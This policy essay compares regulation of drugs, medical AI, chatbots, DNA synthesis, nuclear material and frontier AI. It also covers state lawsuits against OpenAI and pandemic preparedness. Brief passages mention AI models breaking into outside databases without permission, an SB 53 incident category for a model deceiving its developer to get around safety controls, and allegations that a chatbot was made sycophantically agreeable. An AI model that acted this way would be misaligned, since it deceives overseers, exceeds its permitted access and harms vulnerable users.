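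The EU's AI Act extends a similar approach beyond medicine. It classes AI as high-risk according to its use, covering stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI built into regulated products, including medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, document the system and make human oversight possible. They assess their own compliance for most stand-alone systems, so the Act requires less outside scrutiny than drug approval does.

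These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI in regulated products now has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. The technical standards companies need for compliance were running late. Medical software must still meet the EU's existing device rules in the meantime. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause, and the same amendment added the ban on nudification apps.

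### Why chatbots need no approval

American law defines a medical device by its intended use, which regulators judge largely from what the company claims. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore answer medical questions without counting as a device, as long as its maker does not market it for diagnosis or treatment. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said more than 230 million people a week asked the chatbot about health and that the new section was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

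The AI Act has a similar gap. A chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because someone could use it to rank job applicants. If an employer adapts it for that purpose, the employer may take on the maker's duties. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not need permission to release the models.

| | Stated use | Check before release |
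|---|---|---|
| **New drug (US)** | Required | The FDA reviews trials on patients |
| **Medical AI (US)** | Required | The FDA reviews it, usually by comparison with an earlier device |
| **Stand-alone high-risk AI (EU)** | Required | Mostly the maker's own assessment, from December 2027 |
| **General-purpose chatbot (US and EU)** | Not required | No approval |

Requiring approval for every use of a chatbot would be impractical. Chatbots have a great many uses, and companies replace their models every few months, while drug trials take years. But a regulator could require approval before a company promotes a chatbot for a particular medical purpose, and could require reports of serious harm from any use.

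Such reports would matter because even rare problems affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of some 800 million users each week. The estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone worse, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. OpenAI published the estimate voluntarily, whereas a drug company with a comparable signal would have to investigate and report to a regulator.

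### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

With no approval requirement or mandatory monitoring for chatbots, American states have turned to the courts. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding better safeguards. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the letter cited at least six deaths to which chatbots had allegedly contributed. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, each in its own courts.

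The eight states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it to be agreeable in ways that reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm or violence. They also allege that it gives dangerous medical advice, according to Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). They rely on consumer-protection law, which bans misleading claims, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers a community. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that the states did not wait for federal AI rules.

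The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that some also want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they also want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. That demand has little to do with misleading advertising, and no American legislature has imposed such a rule on the industry.

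OpenAI answered that no system is perfect. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to protections for younger users, parental controls and reminders to take a break. The company also offered to work with the states on industry-wide policies. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The opioid cases show how uncertain public nuisance claims are. Drug makers, distributors and pharmacies agreed to pay more than $50 billion to settle claims by states and local governments, many of them based on public nuisance. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the doctrine did not cover the sale of a lawful product. That ruling does not bind courts in other states.

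The consumer-protection claims look easier to prove, because the states can compare OpenAI's public statements about safety with its internal records. Private plaintiffs who sue over a death have to show that the chatbot helped cause it, which is hard when the person was already ill. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let one such suit proceed, brought by a mother against another chatbot company, Character.AI, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

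The lack of approval also leaves OpenAI more exposed to lawsuits in one respect. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that makers of the most strictly reviewed medical devices are largely protected from injury claims under state law, because the FDA has already judged the product. A chatbot company has no comparable defence, so some firms might come to prefer a licence to facing lawsuits under the laws of fifty states.

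Lawsuits come after the harm, and they require a defendant against whom a plaintiff can prove a case and enforce a judgment. OpenAI has revenue, an American address and records of its users' conversations. An open-weight chatbot on a private computer may leave no such records, and its developer may be in a country where an American judgment cannot be enforced.

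## Preparing to detect and withstand misuse

Lawsuits would be of little use after a deliberate epidemic, because the culprit might be dead or unknown and no payment would undo the deaths. Other protections limit the damage regardless of who caused it. Most would also work against a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident, so governments have a reason to pay for them even if they doubt that anyone will attack.

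### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use succeeds, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps, while societal adaptation acts on the last three, assuming the capability is already in circulation.

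Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can keep employees' contact details private, so the criminal has fewer people to write to (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise the emails and let very few of them open the most sensitive files (defence). If the criminal steals files anyway, false documents planted among the real ones make the theft less useful (remedy). The first two rows below give more of the paper's examples, and the third applies the scheme to biology.

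| | Avoid the harmful use | Defend against it | Remedy the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fake media in an election** | Criminalise interference, check that social media users are human | Label the origin of content, warn the public | Investigate openly, rerun the election in extreme cases |
| **Cyberattack on infrastructure** | Agree on prosecution across borders | Share warnings, use AI to find intrusions | Keep spare capacity, plan rapid repairs |
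| **Deliberate epidemic** | Screen DNA orders, prosecute offenders | Early warning, clean air, respirators | Treatment, vaccines, protected essential services |

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions on models, which they expect to weaken as training gets cheaper. But they make no claim about how well their example measures would work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". The evidence from biology is better, because health agencies have long experience of detecting and containing outbreaks.

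### Esvelt's plan

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who welcomed the new DNA screening policy, set out a strategy for biology in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a pandemic, and that a few of them would be impossible to deter. He based this on trends in the spread of laboratory skills, and acknowledged that nobody then knew of a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. The 2025 laboratory trial does not settle whether he was right, because it tested beginners and his prediction was about trained scientists.

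His plan starts with delay. Besides screening DNA orders, he proposes a treaty against experiments that would identify viruses capable of causing pandemics, and liability insurance for research that could cause a catastrophe. The delay is meant to give time to build the plan's other two parts, a warning system that can recognise any spreading pathogen and defences that stop most infections.

### What a delay costs

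Early in an outbreak, cases grow by a constant factor in each period. The growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

An outbreak that doubles every four days grows from 100 infections to 3,200 in twenty days. If each patient has had ten close contacts, health workers then have to trace 32,000 people instead of 1,000. Isolation and tracing may be able to stop the outbreak at 100 infections but not at 3,200.

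| Delay | Doubling every 4 days | Doubling every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 7 days | 3.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 20 days | 32-fold | 4-fold |
| 30 days | 181-fold | 8-fold |

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has faced the slower case in 2026. Its outbreak involves Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the more familiar Ebola virus, which has no licensed vaccine or treatment. *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026* (Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues, 2026) estimates an early doubling time of about ten days.

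In mid-April, officials began to worry about deaths in the north-east of the DRC. The local laboratory tested the first samples on 30 April and got negative results. WXXI News' *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026) explains that the country's standard testing machine could not detect this species of Ebola. Scientists identified the virus only after samples had travelled hundreds of miles to the capital, Kinshasa. The government declared an outbreak on 15 May. If cases doubled every ten days, they would have grown roughly eightfold over that month.

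The virus had probably been spreading for much longer. Mutations in the first genomes point to infections in January or February, though the scientists had too few genomes to fix the date, according to *Kesk-Aafrika ebolapuhang möllas varjatult mitmeid kuid*, ERR's Estonian account of a study in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors had mistaken early cases for malaria and typhoid. *Oxford-Serum Ebola Vaccine Becomes First Bundibugyo Shot to Begin Efficacy Testing* (Santhosh, 2026) reports more than 12,200 cases and 6,000 deaths by 30 November.

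Uganda faced the same virus, also without a vaccine, and ended its outbreak. Every Ugandan patient in the genetic study belonged to a chain of infection from Congo. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) credits the health authorities' fast response after laboratories confirmed cases in May. The comparison is imperfect because Uganda's responders did not have to work amid the violence of eastern Congo, but it suggests that early action can contain an outbreak even before a treatment exists.

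### Sequencing sewage and swabs

Most disease surveillance looks for chosen targets. PCR, the method behind many COVID-19 tests, finds a particular stretch of genetic code. It is cheap and sensitive, but SecureBio's *Metagenomics* likens it to searching a document for a single word. A test for the wrong stretch finds nothing, as happened in Congo. For the same reason, American sewage tests missed a strain behind about 5–10% of the country's measles cases in 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* (2026). Officials later released a corrected procedure.

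Untargeted sequencing, or metagenomics, reads a sample of all the genetic material present. Software can then compare the fragments with known pathogens, look for signs of genetic engineering, and search for any sequence that is growing exponentially. Esvelt's case for the method relies on the search for exponential growth, because every pandemic has to grow that way at some stage. The method could therefore reveal a virus that spreads for years before anyone falls ill, as HIV did. SecureBio's detection team, formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, reports that software for spotting engineering has already found one engineered virus in American sewage, a harmless one from vaccine development.

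Wastewater monitoring covers everyone connected to a sewer, including people who never see a doctor. The Brown University Pandemic Center counts more than 3,000 monitoring sites in 58 countries that use PCR, sequencing and other methods. Deep untargeted sequencing is much rarer. CASPER, the main American network, collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites in two years, or about 45 per site, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). Esvelt recommends daily sequencing at major airports.

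The network once detected a single measles case among more than a million people, though SecureBio (2026) cautions that nobody knows how many cases it missed. The network's fastest alert came seven days after sample collection, and the team hopes to reach five days and eventually three. For an outbreak that doubles every four days, cutting the delay from seven days to three would halve the number of infections by the time of the alert. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network at air hubs could cost tens of millions of dollars.

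Sewage monitoring is of little use where few homes have sewers, so many places need to sequence samples from patients instead. In Boston, SecureBio has collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs from volunteers. ERR reports that sequencing recovered complete genomes in the Congolese outbreak after rapid tests had failed. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Nuzzo, 2026) argues that suitable tests for Bundibugyo already existed, but there was no system for getting them into use. Nuzzo recommends tests that recognise whole families of viruses, regional sequencing laboratories, and funding that continues between epidemics.

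Laboratories can help only if someone reports the first suspicion. DW's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* quotes a Red Cross report of widespread fear after a series of deaths in one Congolese health zone from 30 March. The WHO heard of an unknown illness there on 5 May.

### Cleaner air and better respirators

Clean air works before anyone has identified the pathogen. People breathe out particles that carry viruses, and ventilation replaces the air that holds them. If the air in a room mixes well, the time it takes to clear most of the particles is roughly:

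hours to remove 95% of particles ≈ 3 ÷ air changes per hour

In an hour and a half, a room with two air changes an hour clears a certain share of the contaminants in its air. An aircraft cabin in flight has more than twenty air changes an hour and clears the same share in under nine minutes. Esvelt notes that bringing ordinary buildings up to that level is expensive and often noisy.

He has more hope for germicidal light at wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres. Proteins absorb this light so strongly that it hardly penetrates the outer layer of skin or the film of tears over the eye, yet it kills germs in the air and on surfaces. How well the lamps can work depends largely on the exposure limit, and in 2022 one safety body allowed about twenty times as much daily skin exposure as another. At that time, nobody had measured how much the lamps reduce infection among people. Running them cost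 $10,000–20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, or at least $100,000 a year for a school of 1,000 square metres. Efficient LEDs would be cheaper, but LEDs would first have to become about 50 times as efficient.

For a lethal epidemic, Esvelt also wants powered respirators, which are masks with a small pump that supplies filtered air, for the workers who provide food, water, power, policing and health care. He estimates that these workers make up about 10% of Americans, or 34 million people, and equipping them at an assumed $500 each would cost about $17 billion. He wrote that even the best-prepared countries lacked enough protective equipment for most key workers, and that no respirator yet existed that was comfortable and reliable enough for untrained people.

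### A vaccine in a hundred days

Rapid vaccines rely on designs that developers have already tested against other diseases. *Three vaccine designs in the race to contain Bundibugyo Ebola*, from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), describes how a developer keeps a delivery system ready and adds key parts of the new virus. CEPI funds several designs at once in case one fails, and pays for doses before anyone knows whether they work. After COVID-19, when the first authorised vaccine took about eleven months, governments and companies adopted the goal of having vaccines, tests and treatments within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The Bundibugyo outbreak has tested that goal.

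| 2026 | Days since the WHO emergency | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January or February | Before it | First infections, on genetic evidence |
| 17 May | 0 | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 13 July | 57 | First safety trial of a vaccine designed for this virus |
| 25 August | 100 | Two such vaccines in safety trials, none ready for use |
| 30 November | 197 | First trial of whether one of them prevents the disease |

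The University of Oxford (2026) ran the July trial, and the Serum Institute of India makes the vaccine being tested. Lurie and Kelland, in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, call the response faster than anyone could have imagined a decade ago, although the outbreak was far from contained. The official count in the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission clock* (2026) starts on the day the emergency was declared, so it leaves out the three or four months when the virus probably spread undetected.

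Other products may help sooner. Researchers are testing an existing Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, against Bundibugyo. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may have begun in February* (2026) reports that health workers who had received it earlier survived infection and seemed to have milder illness, which is encouraging but not proof that it works. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) describes a trial of an antiviral pill for people recently exposed. Early spending has been small compared with the damage. Nation Thailand's *CEPI allocates about US$60 million for Bundibugyo Ebola vaccines* reports that in June CEPI set aside about $60 million for vaccines, most of it for the American company Moderna.

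Even a vaccine that met the target could arrive too late for a fast respiratory virus. Esvelt points out that the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans within 100 days of being sequenced. He therefore puts respirators and clean air ahead of medicines, although most pandemic budgets favour medicines.

### Funding protection first

Differential technology development means funding protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangers they guard against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. It suits technologies that governments cannot halt, because it only requires influencing which inventions come first.

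Palya and Nelson propose spending $65–80 million over five years on software that recognises dangerous DNA by its function. They argue that building it before AI design tools mature would be easier and cheaper than repairing the defences after a failure. The timetable may be too slow for such a fast-moving field, because the first two years would be spent on definitions and test data.

It is also hard to decide what counts as protective. Function-based screening software could be misused, and OpenAI's offer of its biology models to defenders depends on the company building powerful biology models. Respirators, ventilation and sewage sequencing are safer investments because they have almost no harmful use. They also need public money more, since few customers buy protection before a pandemic starts.

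AI can strengthen some of these defences. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AI's contribution to solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threats. SecureBio gives AI models the suspicious fragments that its software flags, which has cut its human reviewers' work by about 80%. The gain may be smaller in vaccine development, where most of the delay comes from testing, manufacturing and distribution. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that scientists could already design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus.

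### One attacker and many defenders

Esvelt is pessimistic about the balance between attack and defence, meaning whether a technology does more for those who cause harm or for those who prevent it. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he warns that many people could become able to start a pandemic while everyone else could do little to defend against it. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and a vaccine has to reach each person separately. Software is easier to defend because a company can send a repair to millions of computers at almost no cost.

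Stopping an epidemic does not require protecting everyone, however. If each infected person would normally infect R others, the outbreak shrinks once defences prevent more than this share of infections:

share to prevent = 1 − 1/R

If R = 3, defences must prevent more than two-thirds of infections for cases to fall. Cleaner air that halved transmission, combined with masks that halved it again, would achieve this, leaving each patient infecting 0.75 others on average. For measles, where R is usually put at 12 or more, defences would have to prevent over nine-tenths of infections, and no current combination of air cleaning and masks is known to do that. An attacker therefore has a large advantage when the virus is very contagious and society is unprepared, and a much smaller one when the virus is moderately contagious and buildings have clean air.

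The researcher Carl Shulman guesses that, with years of warning, some rich countries could fully protect their people from an extreme pathogen using today's technology, but only by spending on the scale of the Second World War. He doubts that any country would spend that much because of a speculative risk.

### Cuts between crises and unequal protection

Governments have often failed to maintain much cheaper preparations. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* summarises a September 2026 report by the non-profit Trust for America's Health, which says that Congress kept the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at about $9.1 billion, but that by May the agency had lost about 3,600 staff, 28% of its workforce, since late 2024. States no longer have to report six food-borne pathogens to one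 CDC surveillance network, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public health cuts raise risk of deadlier foodborne illness outbreaks, experts say* (2026). The health department denies that the cuts have weakened its response.

International funding has the same weakness. In January 2026, the secretariat that tracks the 100-day goal warned that budget cuts and reliance on a few funders had put the goal out of reach in many areas, Health Policy Watch reported. Four months later Bundibugyo appeared, and CEPI had to appeal for emergency money during the epidemic.

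Preparations that are also useful in ordinary years should be easier to justify. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infections cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or roughly $2,000 per worker, so an employer might pay for cleaner air just to reduce sick leave. Sewage monitoring already helps local officials find measles. Stockpiled respirators have no such everyday use, so they are probably the easiest item to cut.

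Poorer countries complain that they receive protection last. During COVID-19, rich countries bought enough vaccine for their populations several times over while others waited. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 without settling its hardest part, an annex on sharing new pathogens and the products developed from them. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the dispute. Richer countries want open databases so that developers can start at once, as they did when Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome. Lower-income countries want firm guarantees of vaccines in return for sharing, and some would release the data only to users who sign a contract with the WHO. The deadline for the annex is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

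The Bundibugyo vaccine trials are at least taking place in Congo, where health workers would be the first to receive a successful vaccine. Doctors Without Borders is already asking for a price close to the cost of manufacture, AP reports. The Medicines Patent Pool (2026), which negotiates licences for cheaper medicines, wants poorer countries to have the know-how and factories before an emergency begins. Early detection is less likely to cause conflict between rich and poor countries, because finding an outbreak in one country also protects its neighbours. A test that could recognise the virus in April would have helped Congo first and might have prevented Uganda's imported cases.

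## Combining partial controls into a regulatory design

Early warning, order screening, user checks and inspections all miss some attempts to cause harm, so a government has to judge how much protection they give together. That depends mainly on whether they miss the same attempts, and on whether a determined buyer can go somewhere the controls do not apply.

### Adding up incomplete controls

Suppose three controls stop 50%, 60% and 70% of harmful attempts. If they work independently, so that getting past one makes it no easier to get past another, the share that beats all three is:

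0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%

The best control alone would let 30% through. Adding the two weaker ones stops four-fifths of those, leaving 6%. But if all three fail in the same cases, everyone who gets past the best control also gets past the others, and 30% still succeed.

Real controls probably fall between these extremes. Imagine that a fifth of attempts come from people whom none of the three can stop. To keep the same overall rates, the controls must stop 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% of everyone else. The share that gets through is:

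0.2 + 0.8 × (0.375 × 0.25 × 0.125) ≈ 0.21, or 21%

That is more than three times the 6%, although each control still stops the same share of attempts overall. Testing the controls one at a time would not reveal the difference. A fourth control with the same blind spot could lower the figure to 20% at best, while one that stopped half of all attempts, whoever made them, would lower it to about 10%.

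Some controls share a blind spot. AI companies' vetting, DNA suppliers' customer checks and the rules on dangerous pathogens all rely heavily on credentials, and the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had genuine ones. Sewage sequencing and ventilation work the same way no matter who released the pathogen. Shared software can create another common weakness. If every DNA supplier uses the same screening list and algorithm, any gap affects all of them at once, though a single update can also fix it for all of them.

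Zakaria and colleagues compare biosecurity to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which each control has holes and the others cover some of them. The number of controls is a poor guide to their combined strength. Harris listed 27 kinds of governance measure and marked which ones existed anywhere for each technology in 2016. Biology had 25 and nuclear technology 21, plus one partial case, yet she judged nuclear technology easier to govern. Several of the biological measures rested on a single country's law, and biology lacked international inspection, the most important measure in the nuclear case.

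### Why 90% participation is not 90% protection

A control also has to cover the sources people can turn to. Suppose all DNA suppliers are the same size, those that screen orders catch 90% of the harmful ones, and each harmful buyer tries once. The table shows the share of harmful orders stopped.

| Suppliers that screen | No harmful buyer looks for a lax supplier | Half do | All do |
|---|---|---|---|
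| 50% | 45% | 23% | 0% |
| 90% | 81% | 41% | 0% |
| 99% | 89% | 45% | 0% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If half of harmful buyers look for a lax supplier, raising participation from 90% to 99% raises protection by about four percentage points. Persuading the last 1% then doubles the protection, because those buyers have no lax supplier left to find. The column in which every harmful buyer finds a lax supplier is too pessimistic, since finding one takes effort and the supplier may be unable to make or ship what the buyer wants. Still, Zakaria and colleagues conclude that the least strict combination of checks available sets the level of protection.

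One response is to hide which suppliers might let a harmful order through. Besides their target for the share of suppliers that screen, Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that nobody can easily tell which suppliers are lax. Unless every supplier has to screen, this secrecy conflicts with certification, because honest laboratories need to know which suppliers they may use.

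An AI model with open weights is like a supplier that does not check its customers, so vetting the users of hosted models restricts access only to abilities that open models do not yet have.

### Five regimes compared

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and its closest equivalent for the most capable models is California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026)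 names only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as companies the law covers in practice.

| | What is scarce | Who carries the duty | What triggers it | Check on compliance | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** (safeguards under the NPT) | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Governments, which bind plant operators | Holding civilian nuclear material | International inspectors check accounts and sites | Referral to the UN Security Council, possible sanctions |
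| **Chemical** (weapons treaty) | Warfare agents and their close precursors | Governments, which bind factories | Listed chemicals above a set weight | International inspections | Loss of treaty rights, possible sanctions |
| **Biological** (weapons treaty) | Nothing that inspectors could count | Governments | Hostile purpose | None, apart from annual reports that many members skip | Complaint to the Security Council |
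| **Synthetic DNA** (US policy, in full force from October 2027) | Companies that can make DNA to order | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | An order of 50 or more nucleotides | A federal agency tests suppliers and software | Loss of federal funding for up to five years |
| **Frontier AI** (California) | Large clusters of advanced chips | The developer | A training run above 10²⁶ operations | Mostly the developer's own reports | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |

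The older regimes put duties on governments, while the newer ones put them on companies and universities. The newer approach suits technologies that private laboratories develop, and it lets ordinary courts and agencies enforce the rules without the Security Council. But the penalties vary widely. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum fine is $1 million (0.2% of revenue), while the EU's proposed 5% penalty for DNA suppliers would be $25 million.

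### Lists, functions or capability thresholds

Nuclear rules list the materials they cover, and the list is short because only a few materials can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Everyone who holds one knows that the rules apply. Biology and AI have no short, stable list that would give regulators the same clarity. General-purpose software is especially hard to control with a list. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that the main international and European export lists leave out software that is "generally available to the public". An AI model with published weights could therefore be exempt because anyone can download it, although that is also what makes it hardest to control.

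Rules based on function cover new agents, but applying them requires predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, review methods that infer function from a protein's predicted shape or from patterns found by machine learning. They think these methods are promising but report that suppliers rarely use them in routine screening, and that the methods will still need to be combined with lists and expert review.

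A capability threshold covers an AI model based on what the model can help people do. It tracks the danger most closely but takes the longest to measure. A single laboratory trial with beginners took more than a year to prepare. Regulators have used the number of computing operations in training as a substitute, but it is already becoming less reliable. By Anthropic's figures, most of its 2026 models fell below 10²⁶ operations, so they may not count as "frontier" under SB 53. Anthropic would still have duties under the law if it had trained any model above that threshold.

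The chemical treaty sets one threshold for declaring a chemical and a higher one for inspections, which is a better pattern than the nuclear list. An AI law could use a low computing threshold to trigger light requirements, such as registering a model and running standard tests, and apply stronger safeguards depending on the test results. Setting the first threshold slightly wrong would then add little burden for developers. DNA screening already works roughly this way, since a match leads to a closer look at the customer and only rarely to a refusal.

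### Law, funding conditions or market access

Trade gave the nuclear regime much of its force, because a state that wanted to buy a reactor usually had to let inspectors in. A screening rule for the whole American DNA market would rely on the same incentive. Mehta and Hopkins suggest reinforcing it through trade agreements in which governments recognise one another's screening certificates.

The comparison does not hold where there are many suppliers, as in DNA synthesis, or where suppliers charge nothing. A developer that gives away an AI model makes no sale on which a government could set conditions. Governments can still use market access to influence companies that want American or European customers, which is the assumption behind the EU's ban on nudification apps.

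Funding conditions are the quickest tool, since a president can impose them without Congress, but they do not cover private buyers and are easier to undo than a statute. Kato and colleagues observe that because each country has chosen its own mix of controls, the scrutiny an order receives can depend more on where the buyer places it than on how risky it is.

Funding conditions can come first, supporting the first tests and giving suppliers a reason to build screening systems. A statute can then extend a method that already works. Mehta and Hopkins warn that requiring outside screening services before good tests exist could shrink the market, but they think American standards are now mature enough for a wider requirement.

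### Company reports or outside testing

Operators of nuclear plants keep their own accounts of nuclear material, and inspectors check them with independent measurements. California's SB 53 adopted the self-reporting half of this arrangement for frontier AI. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, objecting that it applied a blanket restriction to frontier AI. According to Lawfare, that bill would have required outside audits, a means of shutting models down, and liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom then convened a group of researchers and policy experts, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the approach behind SB 53 under the motto "trust but verify".

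*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. A law that makes companies disclose what they know gives legislators better evidence for the next one. Two contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, but the paper does not treat disclosure as sufficient and calls for California to strengthen outside evaluation.

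SB 53 contains little verification so far. The law does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that developers must describe the role of any evaluators they do use, and that they may remove trade secrets and security details from their published plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cites the California report's warning that tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. The group expects the state to be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted that audit provisions could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

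An audit depends on reliable measurements. Inspectors have widely accepted methods for weighing and analysing plutonium, but evaluators have no comparable agreement on how to measure dangerous abilities in an AI model. Mehta and Hopkins similarly argue that, without validated ways to test DNA screening software, a mandate risks producing paperwork without much security. A government therefore needs to fund test methods before it requires certificates based on them.

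In the meantime, regulators could have the power to inspect on suspicion, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Under the treaty, a challenge inspection can begin at 12 hours' notice, and stopping one takes a three-quarters vote of the 41-member council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Governments did not use these inspections for decades, probably in part because one government has to accuse another. A national regulator inspecting a company would not face that diplomatic problem.

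### Incident reports

Reporting matters more than the number of refusals suggests, because someone whom one supplier turns away can try another. Take the case in which 90% of suppliers screen and catch 90% of harmful orders. An order placed at random has a 19% chance of getting through. If nobody hears about refusals, a buyer who keeps trying will eventually succeed. Suppose instead that each refusal leads the authorities to stop the buyer with probability r. The chance that the buyer ever succeeds is:

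0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.81 × r)

With the same screening software, the buyer succeeds about 70% of the time if the authorities act on one refusal in ten, 32% if they act on half, and 19% if they act on all of them.

For AI, SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review lists four kinds of incident:

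- unauthorised access to a model's weights
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

Defining a reportable incident is harder for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA keeps a database of smuggled nuclear material, and a stolen fuel rod is plainly an incident. Ziosi and colleagues describe AI models that have found unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Such a break-in, if it injured nobody, would not clearly fit any of California's four categories, although regulators would learn a lot from it. A definition broad enough to include every such case could make the serious ones hard to find, so Ziosi and colleagues treat how to sort reports as one of California's main unsettled choices. The law covers only a handful of companies, so officials could probably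 read far more reports per company than investigators can for DNA orders, where thousands of false alarms are likely.

Aviation offers a better model for reporting near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other aviation staff, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those who promptly report unintentional violations. Similar protection might lead AI companies to disclose more, though it should not cover deliberate or repeated failures. Zakaria and colleagues cite a proposal to legally protect DNA suppliers that share information about suspicious orders. They also note that a supplier in a country without a screening policy may have nobody to report to.

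### Fixed rules or scheduled revision

Computing thresholds, unlike the nuclear ones, go out of date. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then in four years a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10²⁷ operations to train today.

Some rules already require periodic review. NTI reports that the American DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years. California requires large developers to review their safety plans every year. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's limited scope but argues that the law's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps updating the definition of a frontier model.

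Scheduled reviews do not always lead to revisions. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export lists for arms and dual-use goods, meet every year and decide by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used this rule to impede updates, and that other members have introduced controls outside the arrangement. Regulators can avoid such deadlock by letting a technical body change a threshold within limits set by law, with legislators able to overrule it. The law also needs to specify what happens if a review does not take place, because if the old threshold stays in force, those who benefit from it gain from delay.

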